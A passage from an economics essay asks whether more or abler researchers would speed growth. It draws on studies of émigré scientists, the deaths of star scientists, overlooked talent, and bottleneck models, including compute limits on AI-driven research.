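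Shulman argued that able people also benefit those around them, citing the larger income gap between countries, which some regressions put at about 6% per point of average national IQ. At that rate, a 15-point rise would multiply output by 2.4, compared with 1.16 at 1% a point. But the data on national IQ are very poor. The best-known collection, by the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen, originally had test results for fewer than half of its countries and estimated the rest from neighbouring countries' scores. Some of its averages came from small, unrepresentative groups of schoolchildren. Even good data would not show how much ability raises income, since wealth also raises test scores.

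Instead of national IQ, Shin (2026), in *Beyond headcount and human capital*, uses a World Bank index of health, learning and employment, which is a better measure of skills. Shin turns each country's score S into a productivity level, exp((S − 325)/100), where 325 represents full potential. At a score of 225, a worker's expected lifetime productivity is 37% of the full level. Multiplying this level by population accounts for about 85% of the variation in total output among 144 countries, though much of that fit comes from large countries producing more. Shin warns that a comparison at one date cannot show how growth would respond to a change, so it remains unclear how much richer a country would become by raising its people's skills.

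### Whether better researchers can replace more researchers

In semi-endogenous growth theory, lasting growth needs ever more research effort. The population may soon stop growing, so Jones asks whether the same number of researchers could keep getting better instead. He uses an equation for human capital, h, which means a person's productive skill:

dh/dt = u h^ψ − δ h

Here u is the share of time a person spends learning, δ is the rate at which skills fade, and ψ measures how much existing skill helps in acquiring more. If ψ is below 1, skill rises towards a fixed level:

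h = (u/δ)^(1/(1−ψ))

With ψ at 0.5, for example, doubling the time spent learning eventually makes people four times as skilled, but the improvement then stops, so better education has only a level effect. The economist Robert Lucas assumed in 1988 that ψ is exactly 1. In that case skill grows at the constant rate u − δ for as long as people keep learning, and rising skill can substitute for a growing number of people.

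Jones finds essentially no evidence for Lucas's assumption. Some children may learn faster because their parents are well educated, but the assumption requires a child whose parents have twice the skill to learn twice as much per hour. It also implies that countries with more schooling grow permanently faster than others. Growth should therefore have sped up during the twentieth century as people spent longer in school, but it did not.

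The same argument applies to enhancement if it reaches a limit. Doubling every researcher's ability is then like doubling the number of researchers, which with γ at a third eventually makes people 26% richer, in addition to any extra output from abler workers using existing technology. To replace population growth of 1% a year, ability would have to grow by 1% a year indefinitely. If each IQ point adds 1% to productivity, average IQ would have to rise by one point every year, more than three times the pace of the Flynn effect, and would reach 200 on today's scale after a century.

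People who expect enhancement to compound reply that more able people would also be better at enhancement. A participant in the *SRG 4* discussion made this case by adapting a well-known argument about intelligent machines. Improving people is an intellectual task, so someone who far surpassed everyone else at every intellectual task "could produce even better people", who could do the same again. Others doubted that one mind could master every field at once. One of them pointed out that a wasp might be far smarter than all other wasps and still be unable to build a simple computer.

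Whether the total gain has a limit depends on how each gain compares with the one before. If the first enhanced generation gains 15 points and every later gain is half the previous one, the total never exceeds 30 points. If every gain is as large as the last, there is no limit, but that requires an assumption much like Lucas's, that further enhancements don't get harder to find. In most research, new advances do get harder to find. Each round also takes about 25 years, because enhanced children have to grow up before they can improve on the methods that produced them.

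Even if mental ability has an upper limit, growth could continue for centuries if that limit is far off. Suppose that iterated selection eventually raises everyone by three standard deviations, or 45 IQ points. If each point raises productivity by 1%, workers and researchers would each be 56% more productive, and with γ at a third, income per person would be 1.8 times as high. But if only people above today's 1-in-10,000 level of ability make discoveries, the number of people able to make them would rise about 2,400-fold, and income per person would be 21 times as high. The two estimates differ almost entirely because of how much more they assume an exceptional researcher discovers than a good one.

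## What happens when exceptional scientists arrive, leave or go undiscovered

Persecution, the collapse of a state and sudden deaths have all moved or removed exceptional scientists for reasons unrelated to their research. Because nobody can assign such scientists to countries in an experiment, economists have compared the fields that gained or lost them through these events with similar fields that did not.

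### German chemists in the United States

In April 1933, 67 days after taking power, the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. In 1938 it extended the dismissals to Austria. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) traced all 535 chemists teaching at German and Austrian universities. Ninety-three lost their posts, and 26 of them later worked in the United States.

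The US patent office sorts inventions into technology classes, and German and Austrian chemists held patents in 166 of them. Moser and her colleagues compared the 60 classes where émigrés to America held patents with the other 106, where only chemists who had not come to America did. They counted patents by American inventors, leaving out the émigrés' own. These rose from 149 per class per year before 1933 to 287 afterwards in the émigré classes, but only from 218 to 249 in the comparison classes. After adjustment for the age of each class, foreign patenting and other differences, the émigré classes gained 75 patents a year, or 31% of the comparison average.

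The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to boom. To check, Moser and her colleagues predicted the émigrés' fields from the classes in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when nobody had been planning an American career. The estimated gain rose to 71%. One possible reason is that antisemitism kept émigrés out of the most promising fields. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, rejected Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish.

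Established American inventors who had worked mostly in the émigrés' fields became slightly less likely to patent than other inventors. The growth came from new people, with 35% more inventors entering the émigré classes. Three quarters of the extra entrants had never patented in any of the 166 classes. The 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré had 8 patents between them before 1933 and 568 afterwards, though many were probably too young to have patented earlier.

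The size of the effect is a reason for caution. An extra 75 patents a year in each of 60 classes adds up to about 4,500 a year, counting a patent once for every class it belongs to. That is more than 170 a year for each of the 26 émigrés, only 13 of whom held American patents. Moser and her colleagues note that younger chemists also emigrated and worked in the same fields, so the effect attributed to the professors partly reflects a much larger migration. The estimates also become less certain if they allow for each class continuing its own earlier trend.

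### Soviet mathematicians after 1991

Soviet mathematicians worked largely apart from the West from 1936. That year, a political campaign against Nikolai Luzin, who was accused of saving his best results for foreign journals, frightened other Soviet mathematicians into publishing at home. Soviet and American mathematicians came to specialise in different fields. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. When the Soviet Union collapsed, American mathematicians in some fields therefore faced many new competitors, while those in other fields faced almost none.

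*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) follows the 336 Soviet mathematicians who joined about 29,400 in the United States. These exceptional mathematicians published on average 20 more papers each than the Americans between 1992 and 2008. They also knew things that the Americans did not. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years, and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer, before he found that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

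Borjas and Doran ranked the Americans by how closely their earlier research overlapped with Soviet work. From the usual course of a mathematician's career before 1992, they predicted how many papers each group would publish per year in 1992–99:

| Group | Predicted papers | Actual papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed quarter of Americans | 5,062 | 4,015 | −1,047 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 | +87 |
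| Least exposed quarter | 901 | 1,253 | +353 |
| All established Americans | 9,482 | 8,875 | −607 |
| Soviet émigrés | | 371 | |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,245 | −236 |

The most exposed group published 21% less than predicted. Its members were also more likely to move to weaker universities or stop publishing, and less likely to write a highly influential paper. The émigrés' papers would have raised the total by 4% if everyone else had kept publishing as before. Instead, the total was slightly below the prediction, a difference that chance could explain. A second calculation, running to 2008, put the total 284 papers a year above the prediction, which chance could also explain.

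### Why chemistry grew and mathematics did not

The number of mathematics posts hardly changed. American doctoral departments had 6,008 full-time mathematicians with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, and the leading departments shrank. A department that hired a Soviet mathematician therefore often had one fewer post for an American, and unemployment among new American mathematics PhDs reached 12% in 1991. Chemists could also work in industry, where companies can build more laboratories if they expect a profitable product.

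Journals have limited space too, whereas the patent office has no quota. The number of mathematics papers therefore could not have risen much however good the new work was, which makes the mathematics result harder to interpret. Borjas and Doran also counted citations and found a small increase that chance could explain, but citation counts depend on how many papers are published. Their evidence that newcomers displaced Americans is stronger than their evidence that mathematics gained nothing. They think it plausible that the country got theorems that were slightly more interesting than the ones they replaced.

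Both groups brought unfamiliar knowledge, but the chemists worked in fields where Americans had been patenting less than elsewhere, which left plenty of room for new inventors. The Soviet ideas were most useful to Americans already working on the same problems, and these Americans were also competing with the émigrés for jobs.

The studies also cover different people and periods. The effect in chemistry was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s, after a new generation had entered the field, while the totals for mathematics include only the émigrés and Americans who were already active before 1990. In both cases, established researchers did not benefit. Borjas and Doran studied doctoral students separately. Those with Soviet advisers published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than others, but they were only 3% of students. Students of the Americans most exposed to Soviet competition published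 fewer, and by a rough calculation this loss outweighed the gain.

In Shulman's scenario, research budgets grow with the number of researchers, so the number of posts would not be fixed and chemistry is the better precedent. But Borjas and Doran suspect that new research becomes part of a field only if the field's leading researchers spend time on it, and extra money may not remove that limit.

### When star scientists die or lose their posts

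*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) estimated how much exceptional scientists contribute to their co-authors' output by studying 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active, at an average age of 57. It compared their co-authors with those of eminent scientists who lived, matched by career stage and earlier output. After a star's death, the co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5–8% and did not recover.

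The average star had 47 such co-authors, so together they lost as much output as two to four of them produce, on top of the loss of the star's own work. Co-authors who worked on closely related topics lost more, but those whose star was well connected at the National Institutes of Health, the main funder, did not. This pattern suggests that co-authors lost a source of ideas more than help with funding.

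Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked beyond co-authors to whole subfields. They compared the subfields of 452 star scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 with those of similar stars who lived. Papers by the dead stars' collaborators fell by 21%, while papers by people who had never worked with them rose by 8.6%. Within five years, the increase had made up for the fall.

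Many of the outsiders' papers were important, and the number among the most cited 1% of biomedical research rose by 38%. The outsiders worked on the subfield's main questions but drew on other literature and mostly did not cite the star. Few stars seem to have kept outsiders away by directly controlling grants or journals. More likely, outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure, since they mostly entered fields that had lost an especially accomplished star.

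This does not mean that science would do better without stars. The median star died at 61, and the subfields that grew most were those where the star's work was already losing momentum. Science as a whole did not produce more papers, because the newcomers wrote correspondingly fewer in their old fields. The deaths mainly changed who worked on a subject and which ideas they brought to it.

The economist Fabian Waldinger used the Nazi dismissals to study losses in Germany itself. According to Moser and colleagues' summary of his earlier work, doctoral students suffered when their universities dismissed professors, but colleagues who stayed published about as much as before. Departments still declined for a long time because their later hires were weaker.

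*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares Germany's dismissal of scientists with the damage from Allied bombing. When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss persisted. Losing 10% of its buildings lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. A department can replace a laboratory with money, but it has trouble attracting good scientists after losing its best ones. Because these figures compare departments, they overstate the loss to the world. Some of the dismissed scientists continued their research elsewhere, and good recruits who avoided a weakened department could do the same.

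### People who never became scientists

If exceptional people matter, finding the ones who already exist may be easier than producing more of them. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule followed the later careers of teenagers who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each additional point on the 42-point contest was associated with 2.6% more mathematics papers and 4.5% more citations, so differences in ability mattered even within this tiny group. But contestants from low-income countries published about a third fewer papers than contestants from rich countries with the same score, and received less than half as many citations.

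Some of them may have done equally valuable work outside mathematics. But somebody had already noticed these teenagers and trained them for an international competition. The loss is probably greater among those nobody noticed.

Rich countries also fail to discover talented people. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues linked patents to tax records and found that children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half. Jones emphasises their finding that contact with inventors during childhood has a large influence on whether children become inventors, and that girls, some racial groups and children in poor neighbourhoods get less of this contact than other children with the same maths scores. Bell and his colleagues estimated that the United States would have four times as many inventors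 if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from the richest fifth of families.

Jones also cites Jean-Félix Brouillette's work on women, who made up less than 3% of American inventors in 1976 and still less than 12% in 2016. Brouillette estimates that removing the barriers they face could add up to 0.3 percentage points a year to American growth over the next century. At that rate, people would end the century about 35% richer than they otherwise would be.

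If finding overlooked talent quadrupled the world's research effort, and γ were a third, income per person would eventually rise by 59%, compared with 26% from doubling every existing researcher's ability. The fourfold figure is for American inventors and assumes that every group could match the most successful one, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. But finding overlooked talent requires no population growth or new genetic technology. Countries would have to educate the children, fund research posts for them and forgo the other work they would have done.

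Shulman's estimate already includes most of this gain, because much of his larger research budget would go to people who now have no chance to do research.

### Would someone else have found it?

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. If other people are close to making the same discovery, losing one genius only delays it. *My scientific genealogy and the Toronto ACDC Laboratory, 1988–2022*, a scientist's memoir, contains a guess that somebody else would have found the double helix of DNA within a year or two of Watson and Crick, and a similar estimate for the scientist's own best-known discoveries.

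A short delay is not worth much. If technology improves by 1% a year, getting every discovery two years sooner makes output about 2% higher at any given date. Extra people working on the same problem also save less and less time. Suppose one able person would need 20 years on average to solve it, and that n people work independently, each with the same constant chance of success. Then:

expected wait = 20/n years

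Ten people would need two years and a hundred would need about ten weeks. Adding the first nine people saves 18 years, while adding the next ninety saves less than two. In Jones's idea production function, this kind of duplication makes λ smaller than 1. A large research force can avoid this duplication by working on different problems, provided enough of them are worth solving.

We can't tell from a list of simultaneous discoveries how common they are, because the list leaves out everything that only one person found. Newton and Leibniz independently invented calculus, which suggests that the world could have managed without either one. But both were exceptional, so this is weaker evidence against the importance of ability, and it doesn't suggest that an average mathematician would have invented calculus.

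A larger research force could also be slower to take up new ideas. In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a field published more papers, a larger share of citations went to already famous papers, the list of most-cited papers changed less, and new papers were less likely to displace older work. Chu and Evans think that researchers facing too many papers rely on well-known ones.

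Crowding is not the only possible explanation, because large fields may also be older, with their best problems already solved. Citations also measure attention, and a field can improve without anyone becoming famous. Uncharted Territories' *10 Other Places Where Geniuses Hide* (2024) makes this point with tennis, where people would talk of a golden age instead of a genius if 20 players were as good as Roger Federer. This could explain some of the missing Mozarts in the forum discussion of Bostrom's MegaEarth, but not the fall in productivity growth per researcher, which does not depend on who gets the credit.

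### From hundreds of newcomers to millions

A few exceptional scientists can change a field for decades if they bring knowledge it lacks and the field has room to grow. Much of their effect comes through the people they attract and work with. The evidence does not support the assumption that only people above today's 1-in-10,000 level make discoveries, which led to the 21-fold rise in income at the end of the last section. If that assumption were true, the Soviet influx should have raised mathematical output noticeably, and outsiders should have struggled to replace the work lost after a star's death.

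These studies also involve very small additions of scientists. The Soviet émigrés increased the number of American mathematicians by about 1%, while Shulman's budget would pay for 62 to 124 times as many researchers as the world has now. The German chemists were valuable partly because they knew things that few Americans knew, and a millionth chemist with the same training would add much less than the first. Some of the growth in one field came at the expense of others. The outsiders in Azoulay's study, for example, wrote less on their previous subjects, and not all fields can grow that way at once.

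The experience of mathematics is too pessimistic a guide in one respect, since a richer world could create more posts and journals within a few years. Giving each researcher more hours to read would be harder. If there were 62 times as many researchers, each writing as much as researchers do today, a scientist who now reads one in 100 of the papers in a field would read only one in 6,200.

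## What becomes scarce when genius is plentiful

Reading time is one of several things that do not increase with the number of researchers. Experiments need equipment, medical trials need patients, and new products need buyers. If any of these is hard to expand, it could limit output when geniuses are plentiful, as a shortage of geniuses may limit it now.

### Genius as a third factor of production

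Economists usually explain output with two inputs, capital and labour. In 2019 Seth Benzell and Erik Brynjolfsson added a third, genius, which digital technology cannot copy. In a later version, *Digital Abundance Meets Bottlenecks* (2021), they and Saint-Jacques gave it a more neutral name, the bottleneck input. They wanted to explain why American productivity had grown by only 1.3% a year since 2006, even though computer processing power had risen a million-fold in three decades. Ordinary wages had also stagnated, and real interest rates had fallen.

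A model with only capital and labour has trouble explaining how wages and interest rates could fall together. If machines improve but still need workers beside them, wages should rise. If machines get better at replacing workers, firms should borrow to buy more machines, which pushes interest rates up. But if capital and labour both depend on a scarce third input, wages and interest rates can both fall while the owners of that input collect the gains.

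A simple production function shows when this happens:

Y = [a G^ρ + (1−a) K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Y is output, G is genius, and K is everything else, which here means capital and labour, measured by how much they can do. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on genius, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between G and K. Suppose better software makes ordinary workers and machines 1% more effective while G stays the same. If genius earns a share s of all income, the pay of ordinary workers and capital changes by about:

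(1 − s/σ) percent

As with scarce land, the share of income going to genius grows whenever σ is below 1, but wages and the return on capital fall only if σ is smaller than that share, s. If genius earns a fifth of all income, σ has to be below 0.2, which is a demanding condition. Stagnation can occur at higher values of σ. At 0.3, for example, ordinary pay rises by only a third of a percent for each 1% improvement in technology.

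Benzell and colleagues looked for the scarce input among top earners. In American tax data, about 3% of workers belonged to a "superstar" group with its own, much more unequal pattern of pay. That percentage hardly changed after 1980, but the group's share of national income almost doubled by 2016. This is the pattern a scarce input should show, with its price rising while its supply stays flat. They also counted income that neither ordinary labour nor ordinary capital seems to earn.

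Superstars' extra income, however, may not be a reward for ability. Benzell and colleagues allow that superstars' contributions may be "due to genius or luck", and that some of the extra income may come from owning a dominant social network or a patent. More geniuses would not relieve a bottleneck caused by one company's control of a market.

### Where to send a scarce genius

Benzell's model does not specify what geniuses do. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) gives them work that other workers cannot do. Its example of a genius is the mathematician John von Neumann, who was once asked how far a fly travels as it shuttles between two approaching cyclists. The quick method is to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the answer is the distance the fly covers in an hour. Von Neumann answered instantly and said he had summed the infinite series of the fly's trips.

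In the model, questions lie along a line from 0 to 1, and people already know the answer to the one in the middle. Routine workers extrapolate from that answer, and their uncertainty grows in proportion to the distance d from it. The value of their work is:

V_R = 1 − d/q, or zero if d is greater than q

Beyond the distance q, a guess is too unreliable to act on. Geniuses work out the exact answer to any question, but the cost of doing so rises with the square of the distance:

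V_G = 1 − ηd²

The parameter η measures how hard it is to create new knowledge. The table uses q = 0.25 and η = 2 for a human genius, and adds an AI genius with a slightly higher η of 3.

| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Human genius | Gain from replacing a routine worker with a human genius | AI genius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
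| 0.25 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A genius adds little near the known answer, where routine workers do almost as well, and less at the far ends, where even a genius finds the work costly. The gain is largest at 0.25, the point where routine workers fail. A manager with only a few geniuses should therefore assign them to questions just beyond what routine workers can answer, as long as η, the cost of new knowledge, is no more than 1/(2q²). If η is higher, the best place for a genius is slightly inside the routine workers' range, at a distance of 1/(2ηq).

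Agrawal and colleagues then add an unlimited supply of AI geniuses. Human geniuses move to the most distant questions, because their advantage over the AI, (η_AI − η)d², grows with distance. The AI takes the questions in between, including many that nobody answered before. Routine workers keep their questions at first, but if η_AI is at most 1/q² (16 in this example), they lose all of them once the manager reassigns everyone.

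That displacement follows almost directly from the assumptions. Agrawal and colleagues assume that q is less than a half, so 1/q² is always more than 4. An AI genius can give useful answers at the far ends only if its η is below 4. Any AI good enough for the hardest questions therefore displaces every routine worker, because the manager can have as many copies as the work requires.

The model describes how work is allocated and does not predict growth. The set of questions never expands, and what a genius learns from one question does not help anyone answer the next. In the example, routine workers alone produce an average of 0.25 per question, and unlimited AI geniuses raise this to 0.75. Output then stops rising because additional geniuses have no questions left to answer.

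### When there are more minds than problems

In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, a comment on this model, Garicano (2025) asks what is scarce once AI is plentiful. The answer depends on whether AI can finish a job without a person and whether there are enough problems for it to work on.

If computing power is scarce compared with problems, people remain valuable because their work saves computing time. If computing power is plentiful and AI can work alone, problems become scarce. The people who own the problems collect most of the income, and anyone who knows less than the AI loses their job. But if every job needs a person to exercise judgement, take responsibility or do something physical, human time is scarce and workers earn all the income. Garicano's example is radiology. By 2017 AI models were beating radiologists on some benchmarks, yet in 2025 demand for radiologists and their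 pay were at record highs, because unusual cases and legal liability still required a person.

Firms can also create problems for AI to solve by turning a vague need into a task with the right data and a way to check the result. Suppose a solved problem is worth $1 and the AI solves 80% of the problems it attempts, so each attempt is worth 80 cents on average. If preparing a problem costs 30 cents, firms keep preparing them until computing power is scarce again and earns the remaining 50 cents. If it costs 90 cents, nobody prepares any, and the AI runs out of work. The same would be true of millions of enhanced scientists. Garicano treats the preparation cost as constant, but able people might be especially good at lowering it.

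### The ceiling set by everything else

In Benzell's model genius is fixed and the ordinary inputs multiply. Shulman's estimate and Bostrom's MegaEarth suggest the opposite case, with genius multiplying and something else staying fixed. The production function is the same. If σ is below 1, then ρ is negative, so G^ρ shrinks towards zero as G grows. Output approaches:

maximum Y = K/(1−a)^(σ/(1−σ))

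However large G becomes, only more K can raise this ceiling.

Consider research, with Y as the amount of effective research, G as thinking and K as everything else that researchers need. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives thinking a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for around 70% of American spending on research and development. If G, K and Y all start at 1 and σ is 0.5, the function becomes:

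Y = 1/(0.7/G + 0.3/K)

The table gives research as a multiple of its starting level, with K held fixed. Doubling the thinking raises research by 54%. Ten times the thinking gives 2.7 times the research, and 124 times gives 3.27, close to the ceiling of 3.33 that applies however much thinking is added. Doubling K raises that ceiling to 6.67. There is no ceiling if σ is 1 or higher, though at exactly 1 each doubling of thinking raises research by only 62%.

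| Elasticity σ | Twice the thinking | 10 times | 124 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.75 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 12 | 37 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 29 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 1.7 | 6.3 | 66 | no ceiling |

The first column shows why economists find σ hard to measure. Doubling the amount of thinking gives nearly the same result whether or not there is a ceiling, and history has many more examples of modest changes than of hundredfold ones.

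The ceiling substantially reduces the gains from research. With γ at a third, increasing research effort 124-fold eventually made people five times richer. If only the thinking increases 124-fold and σ is 0.5, they become 48% richer.

This is too harsh on Shulman, because his 124-fold increase is in research spending, which would pay for laboratories as well as salaries. Bloom and colleagues likewise measured research effort by total spending, including equipment. Research directors would also have a strong reason to move money towards whatever was scarce. In the example with σ at 0.5, thinking's share of research income falls from 70% to about 2%, so they would soon buy instruments instead of hiring. The ceiling matters most for inputs that money cannot expand quickly.

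### Inputs that are hard to buy

*Transformative AI and Firms* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2025) lists inputs that could become bottlenecks when genius is plentiful, drawing on Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the intrinsic complexity of some problems, constraints from humans, and the laws of physics. Energy could also become a bottleneck if running additional minds takes a lot of it.

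Time is the clearest example of what becomes scarce. If a new drug takes two years of thinking and eight years of trials, making the thinking instantaneous would still leave the eight years of trials. But a larger research force could develop many drugs at once if there were enough patients and regulators could keep up. The wait therefore delays each discovery without necessarily limiting how many arrive each year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise treats fixed lags of a few years as delaying a burst of technological progress rather than preventing it.

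Permission to build or test new things is harder to expand in parallel. A regulator can hire more staff, but a town that does not want a chemical plant may still oppose it even if geniuses designed it. Public opposition could also grow with the number of proposals.

Companies then have to use the ideas. Chatterji and colleagues describe a firm as a network of steps and expect AI to help most near the end of a process, where fewer remaining steps can hold up the work. For larger gains, a company has to redesign the whole network, but the people who can do that are often needed for current production. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), who writes about technology and business, quotes Agrawal and Gans's warning that AI solutions can look convincing and still "fail in production because of data quality, governance, or human factors". An enhanced human's solution could fail for the same reasons.

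Some obstacles may also affect all firms at once. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* draws this conclusion from Fort and colleagues' finding that the part of growth shared by all firms has weakened. If such obstacles are holding back growth, a large increase in new ideas may do less for the economy than the results for single firms suggest.

Finally, somebody has to want the output. FAI's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from an American think tank, describes a pizzeria that keeps getting better at making pizza. Eventually its customers have had enough and want hamburgers, and not every idea for making pizza helps with hamburgers. Even the rich have only 24 hours a day to enjoy what they buy. This seems a better reason to expect spending to shift towards whatever remains scarce than to expect total demand to stop growing, since people have so far found new things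 to want as they got richer. FAI also makes the point about spending, noting that televisions have become cheap while health care and child care take more of household budgets.

### Estimates of the elasticity in research

In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) estimated how easily researchers and research equipment replace each other. Measuring new ideas by US patent applications from 1968 to 2019, they found an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8. On their account, researchers need ever more sophisticated equipment to find ideas, and its supply has not kept up, but the ideas themselves have not become harder to find.

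Equipment here includes everything from office computers to the Large Hadron Collider, and Growiec and colleagues had to build their own series for it. In that series, the stock of equipment grew by 3.4% a year while the number of researchers grew by 2.1%, so their finding that equipment was the scarcer input depends on how they estimate changes in the productivity of each. Even the narrow range of 0.7 to 0.8 implies very different limits on research. If equipment is held fixed and thinking has a weight of 0.7, the ceiling is 17 times present research at the low end of the range and 123 times at the high end.

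Waldinger's study of how Germany's bombed science departments recovered suggests that a shortage of equipment can be temporary. A country can rebuild a laboratory in a few years, and in a much richer world it could build many.

AI companies have a more specific version of the problem because their researchers need computing power to test ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies used more of it per employee, about 2.6% more for each 1% fall in the relative price. This elasticity of about 2.6 would make researchers and computing power good substitutes.

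But the largest models also grew, and an experiment on a small model may not show what will work on a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate that counted experiments near the scale of the largest models instead of raw computing power. That put the elasticity, σ, at about zero, meaning that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. The difference matters because if σ is above 1, AI researchers might speed up their own improvement without more computing power. If σ is below 1, the speed-up could continue indefinitely only if ideas got easier to find as technology advanced, which would make β negative.

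Neither estimate deserves much confidence. There are only 27 observations, and the companies do not publish how much computing power they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research always used a third as much as training finished models, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this implies that the number of large experiments never changed.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) add other possible bottlenecks in AI research, including data and human judgement about which ideas are worth testing. They also note that the elasticities may change over time, so progress could speed up for a while and then stall when some input runs short. This would be consistent with the formula, in which the first few doublings of thinking bring the largest gains.

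### Weak links and ways around them

Kremer, who also built the population model, proposed in another 1993 paper that one weak link in a chain of production can ruin the whole product. The theory is named after the O-ring, a rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Jones has made this idea central to his recent work on AI. Computers have long been able to invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test, as he points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). In Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he observes that a desk computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

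Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, divide production into tasks and assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between them. Studies of capital and labour as a whole give values between 0.3 and 0.7, and the elasticity between single tasks should be no higher, because part of the measured flexibility comes from machines taking over tasks from people. They also point out that information technology's share of income in American business rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown vastly. If computers could easily replace other inputs, their share should have risen.

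*Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, describes a world with infinitely productive software. Output would rise by only about 2%, because software makes up about 2% of the economy. The ceiling formula gives the same answer if σ is 0.5 and the weight on software is 0.02. If σ is 0.3 instead, the gain is less than 1%.

The history of automation also shows people getting around weak links. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth since then. Machines added little to growth by getting better at jobs they already did, and much more by taking over jobs from people, who improved slowly. The estimate is rough because they relied on an AI research tool to judge which tasks firms had automated and when. If it is even roughly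 right, a model that holds K fixed for a century describes economies poorly.

Even so, their simulations are cautious. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth speeds up until income becomes infinite around 2060, which is best read as a sign that the model no longer applies. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that growth in even the fastest of these scenarios is just 13% in 2040, and predicts at least 30% because it assumes automation will come sooner.

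Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises a more useful objection. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a new idea improves all tasks in a fixed pattern, but in practice the highest rewards go to people who fix whatever is holding everyone else up, so bottlenecks attract effort. AI that works like an additional employee could also ease the shortage of human labour directly. Coey concedes that it is far easier to suggest such changes than to build a model with them. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), at least one model allows growth without limit despite bottlenecks, provided the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

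Better minds may have a different effect here than more minds. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the two for AI. Higher efficiency means more research work from the same computing power, while higher capability reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. Something similar could hold for people. A thousand more ordinary chemists would compete for the same instruments, but an exceptional one might find a method that does not need them. In the example with σ = 0.5, reducing the weight on everything other than thinking from 0.3 to 0.1 would raise the ceiling from 3.3 times present research to 10 times.

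Whitfill and Wu describe how this might work in AI research, where people can choose their experiments more carefully or test an idea on a small scale first. In medicine, a blood test taken one year into a trial could shorten it by nine years if the result predicted ten-year survival. Researchers would normally need a ten-year study to validate the test, unless someone clever realised that they could use stored blood samples from an old trial.

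## When AI supplies the additional minds

So far the additional minds have been human, and people must be raised for about 25 years before they can do any research. An AI model can be copied as many times as the available computers allow, and each copy starts with all of the original's knowledge. If AI could do the work of able researchers, birth rates and embryo selection would no longer limit research, and a company with enough money could add researchers about as fast as it could build data centres. It would still have to pay for laboratories and wait for experiments to finish.

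### A machine that copies people

In *The Duplicator*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, imagines a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that makes identical copies of people. Anyone can make any number of copies, each at some cost. Many organisations now depend on a few overbooked people who are hard to replace. With the machine, copies of the biologist Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on gene editing, could try the experiments that she has no time for, and other copies could move into physics or computer science.

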